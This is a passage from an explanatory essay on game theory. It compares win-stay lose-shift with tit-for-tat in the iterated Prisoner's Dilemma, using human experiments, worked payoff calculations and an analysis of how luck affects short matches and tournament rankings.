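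### A hundred rounds with one partner

All of these matches were short, and a strategy that takes time to work might look better in longer ones. In *Inferring strategies from observations in long iterated Prisoner's dilemma experiments*, Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues (2022) had 92 people in Brussels play 100 rounds with the same partner and 96 others play 100 rounds with a new partner each time. The participants didn't know how many rounds there would be. With payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, cooperation was the best long-run reply to win-stay lose-shift.

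The team used a computer to group the players by how often they had experienced each of the four outcomes, then to divide each group by how the players had responded, without starting from a list of known strategies. For each subgroup the team fitted a model in which players pass through several phases, with different habits in each.

With fixed partners, 30 people mostly experienced mutual cooperation, 30 mostly mutual defection, and 32 a mixture. The cooperative group contained two subgroups that differed mainly in the first 25 rounds. One behaved much like tit-for-tat, answering defection with defection and returning to cooperation when the partner did. The other somewhat resembled win-stay lose-shift, because its members sometimes cooperated after mutual defection to escape it, but they also forgave defections that a win-stay lose-shift player would have punished. After about 25 rounds,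 both subgroups cooperated almost all the time.

Montero-Porras and colleagues conclude that people use strategies resembling tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, but not consistently, and that experiments shorter than 25 rounds mostly capture learning. The second conclusion applies less to experiments like Dal Bó and Fréchette's, where players could learn over many short matches.

The groups reflect what happened to the players, so they don't show which strategy caused it. A forgiving player with a hostile partner would land in the defecting group. Two people in that group did reach cooperation, but only in the last 25 rounds. If everyone in that group would have defected against any opponent, win-stay lose-shift would have earned half a point a round less than tit-for-tat against them. They were a third of the participants, so the loss averaged over everybody comes to about 16 points per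 100-round match. Both rules would have earned 3 points a round against the people who settled into cooperation.

### How people respond to exploitation

The rule's gains from over-generous opponents depend on how long people put up with being exploited.

Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski tested this in 2014 by having people play 60 rounds against a computer program. The 2021 preprint of *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* describes the design. The participants knew only that they would play the same opponent for many rounds. The program used one of four memory-one strategies. Two were extortionate, one strongly and one mildly, and such strategies never score less than the person. The other two were generous, again one strongly and one mildly, and never score more.

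The extortionate programs outscored the people they played, but earned less than the generous programs did. People responded to extortion by withholding some of their cooperation, although cooperating fully would have earned them more. This protest lowers the person's score, but it lowers the program's score more. Against an extortioner that takes a double share, a person who always cooperates gets 2.25 points a round and the program gets 3.5. If the person holds back enough to get only 1.5, a loss of 0.75, the program drops to 2, a loss of 1.5.

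McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the data and found that a model in which people only learn to raise their own scores could not explain how participants behaved when payoff and fairness conflicted. People like these participants are poor targets for win-stay lose-shift because they retaliate even at a cost to themselves.

Lenient players hold out longer, yet the rule gains little from them. Here it defects by mistake in round 2 against tit-for-two-tats:

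| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | C | D* | D | D | C | D | D | D | C |
| Tit-for-two-tats | C | C | C | D | D | C | C | D | D |

The pattern repeats every four rounds until another mistake occurs. Win-stay lose-shift gets 5, 5, 1 and 0 points, an average of 2.75, while its opponent averages 1.5. The rule outscores its opponent but earns less than the 3 points per round it would have had from mutual cooperation. With the benefit at four times the cost, it loses much more, averaging 3.5 points instead of 6. After the same mistake, tit-for-tat would have gone back to cooperating in round 3 and met no retaliation.

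The patient version of grim does more damage. It defects for good after three defections in a row, and win-stay lose-shift always makes the third because the first two went unpunished.

### The score against real people

The estimated mix of strategies in Dal Bó and Fréchette's matches with R = 32, which average ten rounds, is 50% tit-for-tat, 23% always defect, 11% grim, 9% always cooperate and 7% tit-for-tat with an opening defection. After each round the match continues with probability 0.9, so a payoff in round 2 is weighted by 0.9, one in round 3 by 0.81, and so on.

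Against always defect, win-stay lose-shift alternates between 12 and 25 points, for an expected total of (12 + 0.9 × 25)/(1 − 0.81) = 182. Tit-for-tat gets 12 once and 25 from then on, for an expected total of 12 + 0.9 × 25/(1 − 0.9) = 237. Against a player who opens with a defection and then copies the other player's previous move, win-stay lose-shift repeats a three-round cycle of 12, 50 and 25 points, while tit-for-tat alternates between 12 and 50.

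| Opponent | Share | Win-stay lose-shift earns | Tit-for-tat earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat, grim or always cooperate | 70% | 320 | 320 |
| Tit-for-tat with an opening defection | 7% | 285 | 300 |
| Always defect | 23% | 182 | 237 |
| **Average** | | **286** | **300** |

Tit-for-tat scores about 5% more than win-stay lose-shift, and nearly all of its lead comes from games against the defectors. A player who always defected would have averaged 288, slightly more than win-stay lose-shift.

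The result doesn't depend on the estimation method. Against the twelve plans that people wrote down for these matches, win-stay lose-shift scores 285 and tit-for-tat 299, and win-stay lose-shift doesn't outscore tit-for-tat against any of the twelve. The result doesn't depend on the low value of R either, since the totals are 23.5 and 24.7 with the conventional payoffs and the same mix. In the four-round matches with R = 48, where there were fewer defectors, the gap shrinks to 174 against 176.

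Semi-grim opponents would suit win-stay lose-shift better. Against a player with cooperation probabilities (0.95, 0.35, 0.35, 0.05), chosen here to match Breitmoser's description, the rule averages 1.89 points a round over a long match at the conventional payoffs and tit-for-tat averages 1.77, although q2 + q3 is only 0.7. The rule earns more because it tries cooperating after mutual defection, while tit-for-tat keeps defecting until its opponent cooperates. This advantage disappears if about a fifth of the population always defects. It is also absent at Dal Bó and Fréchette's payoffs for the ten-round matches, where the rule gets 299 points and tit-for-tat 302 if both players open by cooperating.

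Mistakes do not rescue the rule either. Fudenberg and colleagues simulated every strategy against the mix they had estimated for each payoff, with one move in eight going wrong. The table gives the expected points for a whole match:

| Benefit ÷ cost | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 0.72 | 6.34 | 12.05 | 25.36 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.40 | 8.71 | 14.64 | 29.01 |
| Always defect | 3.73 | 8.53 | 11.33 | 21.04 |
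| Best strategy that people used | 3.73 | 9.03 | 14.72 | 29.67 |

Win-stay lose-shift scored less than tit-for-tat at every payoff, and the gap was 13% even where the benefit was four times the cost. Those are the sessions in which q2 + q3 was above 1 after a first defection, so the rule did worse even where Young's condition held, at least briefly.

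## What chance does in short matches between people

The scores in those tables are averages. A tournament between people is played once, over a limited number of rounds, so its result can be some way from the average. Young gives this as a second possible reason for the rule's good record. In the 2019 version of his paper, he writes that fluctuations "may play an important role in the limited repetitions of a human tournament". He does not estimate their size or name a human tournament in which they helped the rule.

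The size of the effect is easy to calculate for simple opponents. The result of a short match can differ from the long-run average because luck may not have evened out, the opening moves may still matter, or a human opponent may change strategy during the match. Luck also affects the ranking when each player's total comes from only a few matches.

### Ten rounds and two hundred

The margin between the players changes only when they make different moves, by 5 points in favor of the one who defects.

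An opponent who tosses a coin makes the same move as win-stay lose-shift in half of all rounds. In the other half the margin moves by 5 points, up or down with equal probability. The squared change therefore averages 25/2 = 12.5 per round. Changes in different rounds are uncorrelated, so these squares add up, and after *n* rounds the margin has mean 0 and standard deviation √(12.5*n*). That is about 11 points after 10 rounds and 50 after 200. (The rule always opens by cooperating, which costs it 2.5 points on average and reduces the first of these figures to about 10.)

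Next take an opponent who cooperates at random 40% of the time. Its q2 and q3 add up to 0.8, so by Young's condition it outscores win-stay lose-shift in the long run, by 0.5 points a round. The next table shows how often the rule nevertheless finishes level or ahead:

| Rounds | Average margin for the rule | Standard deviation | Rule finishes level or ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −7.1 | 9.5 | 29% |
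| 20 | −12.1 | 13.9 | 23% |
| 50 | −27.1 | 22.3 | 14% |
| 100 | −52.1 | 31.7 | 6% |
| 200 | −102.1 | 45.0 | 2% |

The average loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while its standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. After ten rounds the standard deviation is larger than the average loss, so there is a fair chance that the rule's weakness won't show. It is ahead in 16% of matches and level in another 13%. After 200 rounds it is ahead or level in only about one match in sixty.

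Young's suggestion is therefore sound for matches of ten or twenty rounds against opponents who move at random and have only a modest advantage. It does not work for an unconditional defector, the opponent that hurts win-stay lose-shift most. Neither player moves at random, so ten rounds between them always end 30 to 5 in the defector's favor. The score is also predetermined against any other opponent that follows a fixed rule without mistakes. Luck can hide the weakness only if the opponent's moves are partly random or one of the players makes mistakes.

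### Matches that have not settled

The opening move can raise or lower the average. In the table, the rule loses 7.1 points in ten rounds instead of the 5 that the long-run figure implies, because it opens by cooperating with an opponent who usually defects.

The opening rounds help win-stay lose-shift against the extortioner from Press and Dyson's paper, which takes twice its opponent's share of the surplus. If both players open by cooperating, the extortioner has a 1/9 chance of defecting after each round of mutual cooperation. In a ten-round match there is a 35% chance, (8/9)⁹, that it never defects, and both players then score 30. On average, win-stay lose-shift loses by 4.5 points over ten rounds, compared with 6.25 under the long-run formula. A 200-round match almost always includes a defection, and the few points saved at the start no longer matter.

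Many of the experiments with people used matches that averaged fewer than ten rounds, and calculations for endless matches are of little use in predicting the score of a single short match.

With people, the long-run prediction can take hundreds of rounds to appear. In theory, people who learn to maximize their own score end up cooperating with an extortioner, which then outscores a generous program. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment in which people played against fixed strategies for either 60 or 500 rounds, and either knew or did not know that their opponent was a computer. The predicted result appeared among people who played 500 rounds and knew they were playing a computer. They cooperated more with the extortioner than people who played only 60 rounds or did not know.

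### Opponents who change during a match

Young's formula also assumes that the opponent's four probabilities stay the same throughout the match, but people's probabilities drift. In the 100-round matches in Brussels, Montero-Porras and colleagues found one group that mostly experienced mutual defection but still tried to start cooperation in the middle of the match. In their fitted model, cooperation in reply to a defection made up 24% of this group's play in rounds 26 to 50 and 12% in rounds 51 to 75. In the last 25 rounds, the group mostly matched what their partners did.

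Such changes need not hurt win-stay lose-shift. Suppose an opponent alternates between equally long stretches of cooperating 90% of the time and 10% of the time, whatever the other player does. Win-stay lose-shift averages 3.65 points a round in the first kind of stretch and 0.85 in the second, or 2.25 overall, the same as against an opponent who flips a coin every round. Tit-for-tat also averages 2.25 against the coin-flipper, but against the changing opponent it averages 2.89 and 1.29, or 2.09 overall. Win-stay lose-shift therefore gains slightly on tit-for-tat when an opponent's rate of cooperation changes, provided the changes don't depend on how win-stay lose-shift plays.

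People's willingness to cooperate probably does drift during a match. *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (Spanknebel and Pawelzik, 2015) explains the drift with a simple form of learning. A person's probability of cooperating rises after each cooperation and falls after each defection, in both cases in proportion to the points earned. Spanknebel and Pawelzik tested the model on the 60-round matches that Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had people play against extortionate and generous programs. Those people cooperated 30 to 40% of the time at the start. Their cooperation rate rose to 70 or 80% against the generous programs and stayed low against the extortionate ones. The model's cooperation rate also rose against the generous programs, and it fell against the extortionate ones.

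In this model, small differences at the start can lead to opposite behavior at the end. In the simplest version, where a person ignores the previous round, people drift toward always cooperating if their cooperation rate is above a certain threshold and toward always defecting if it is below. The threshold is 69% against the strong extortioner and 65% against the strongly generous program.

Spanknebel and Pawelzik do not apply the model to win-stay lose-shift, but the same method gives its tipping point. Against a person with a steady cooperation rate *p*, the rule cooperates in half of the rounds, so the person earns an average of 1.5 points when cooperating and 3 when defecting. The upward and downward pushes on *p* balance when 1.5*p* = 3(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 2/3. The tipping point for tit-for-tat is 65%, so by this model the two rules are about equally good at drawing people into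 cooperation. A person who starts at 40% would drift toward defection against both, and win-stay lose-shift would then score half a point a round less than tit-for-tat.

This simplest version is too crude to describe real players, because it cannot reproduce the difference between extortionate and generous programs. The version that lets people react to the opponent's last move does reproduce it. Spanknebel and Pawelzik used each person's first ten rounds to predict how often that person would cooperate in the last ten. When the model predicted that one person would cooperate 10 percentage points more often than another, the actual difference was about 7 points.

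If people learn in this way, early luck does not even out as a match goes on, because a few lucky rounds can push a person over the tipping point and so affect the rest of the match. A long match would reduce the effect of chance on the score against an opponent with fixed habits, but it might not do so against a person who learns.

### Luck in the ranking

A tournament ranks players by total points, so the rule's place depends on how much luck affects its score compared with its competitors' scores. Against a coin-flipper, such as the random player in the 2011 tournament, win-stay lose-shift's score varies about twice as much as tit-for-tat's, although both have the same average. When the coin-flipper cooperates several times in a row, win-stay lose-shift gets 5 points each time if it was defecting when the run began, and 3 if it was cooperating. Tit-for-tat returns to cooperation after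 one round either way.

Chance favors no strategy on average, but a strategy whose scores vary more will come first more often than its average suggests, and also last more often. Suppose that win-stay lose-shift and tit-for-tat each play ten rounds against each of five opponents who cooperate 40% of the time. Win-stay lose-shift averages about 92 points in total and tit-for-tat about 98. Yet win-stay lose-shift finishes ahead about a third of the time, and it reaches 120 points several times as often as tit-for-tat, though both seldom get that far.

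Against these opponents, tit-for-tat scores 0.14 points a round more than win-stay lose-shift. With 200 rounds per match, win-stay lose-shift finishes ahead only about 2% of the time. It takes roughly 950 rounds in total for tit-for-tat to finish ahead in 39 out of 40 cases. When ten people play ten rounds with each of the others, each person plays only 90 rounds, so the order of two players this close together is mostly luck.

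A single good result in a small human tournament is therefore weak evidence for win-stay lose-shift, but a series of good results is much harder to explain by chance. A rule with a one-in-three chance of finishing ahead of tit-for-tat will do so in five independent tournaments in a row only about once in 200 attempts. Against the opponent from the first table, the rule finishes level or ahead in more than half of ten separate ten-round matches only 4% of the time.

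Luck played little part in win-stay lose-shift's best-documented success, in the 1993 simulations, and its effect was too small to close the rule's gap to tit-for-tat in the 2011 tournament. Chance could still explain a high place in a one-off contest among people. Estimates of how people play suggest that such results should be uncommon, since the rule's expected score was no higher than tit-for-tat's in any of those experiments.

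### When everybody knows the last round

Short matches between people often have a known length, which rewards defecting near the end, but win-stay lose-shift has no rule for changing its play as the end approaches.

In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round matches each over twenty consecutive weekdays, with a randomly chosen partner for each match. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 1. Almost everybody soon came to cooperate at the start of a match. But 58 people then settled on a round, usually one of the last four, from which they would defect whatever their partner did. In at least 80% of their matches once play had stabilized, the other 36 cooperated for as long as their partner did.

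Those 36 steady cooperators played much as win-stay lose-shift or tit-for-tat would. They earned about as much as the other group on the first day, but clearly less on every later day. Each person played about 375 matches, so luck cannot account for the difference.

The next table shows what such late defectors earn from each rule in a ten-round match with these payoffs:

| The opponent defects in | Opponent earns against win-stay lose-shift | Win-stay lose-shift earns | Opponent earns against tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat earns |
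|---|---|---|---|---|
| No round | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| The last round | 52 | 46 | 52 | 46 |
| The last 2 | 50 | 44 | 50 | 44 |
| The last 3 | 52 | 40 | 48 | 42 |
| The last 4 | 50 | 38 | 46 | 40 |
| The last 5 | 52 | 34 | 44 | 38 |
| All 10 | 50 | 20 | 34 | 28 |

If the opponent defects only in the last one or two rounds, the two rules score the same. With three or four late defections, win-stay lose-shift earns 2 points less, or about 5%, because it cooperates again in the third of these rounds. This loss occurs in every match against such a player, whereas good luck raises the score only in some matches.

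The opponent's own score matters more for how play develops. Against tit-for-tat, the opponent does best by defecting only in the last round, and each additional round of defection lowers the opponent's score by 2 points. Against win-stay lose-shift, defecting in the last three, five or even nine rounds earns the same 52 points as defecting only in the last one. An experienced opponent therefore has no reason to wait until the last round, and starting two rounds earlier lowers the rule's score by 6 points or more.

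Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, combined earlier experiments with a new one and found that payoffs and match length strongly affect how much people cooperate at the beginning. But as players gain experience, they tend to cooperate until a certain round and defect from then on, and that round gradually moves earlier.

In Mao and colleagues' experiment, this movement stopped after about a week. They attribute this to the steady cooperators, who made it worthwhile for the others to cooperate through most of the match. That explanation depends on the steady cooperators answering a defection by defecting for the rest of the match. If they had all played win-stay lose-shift, they would have cooperated again two rounds after an early defection, and the others would have had much less reason to delay defecting.
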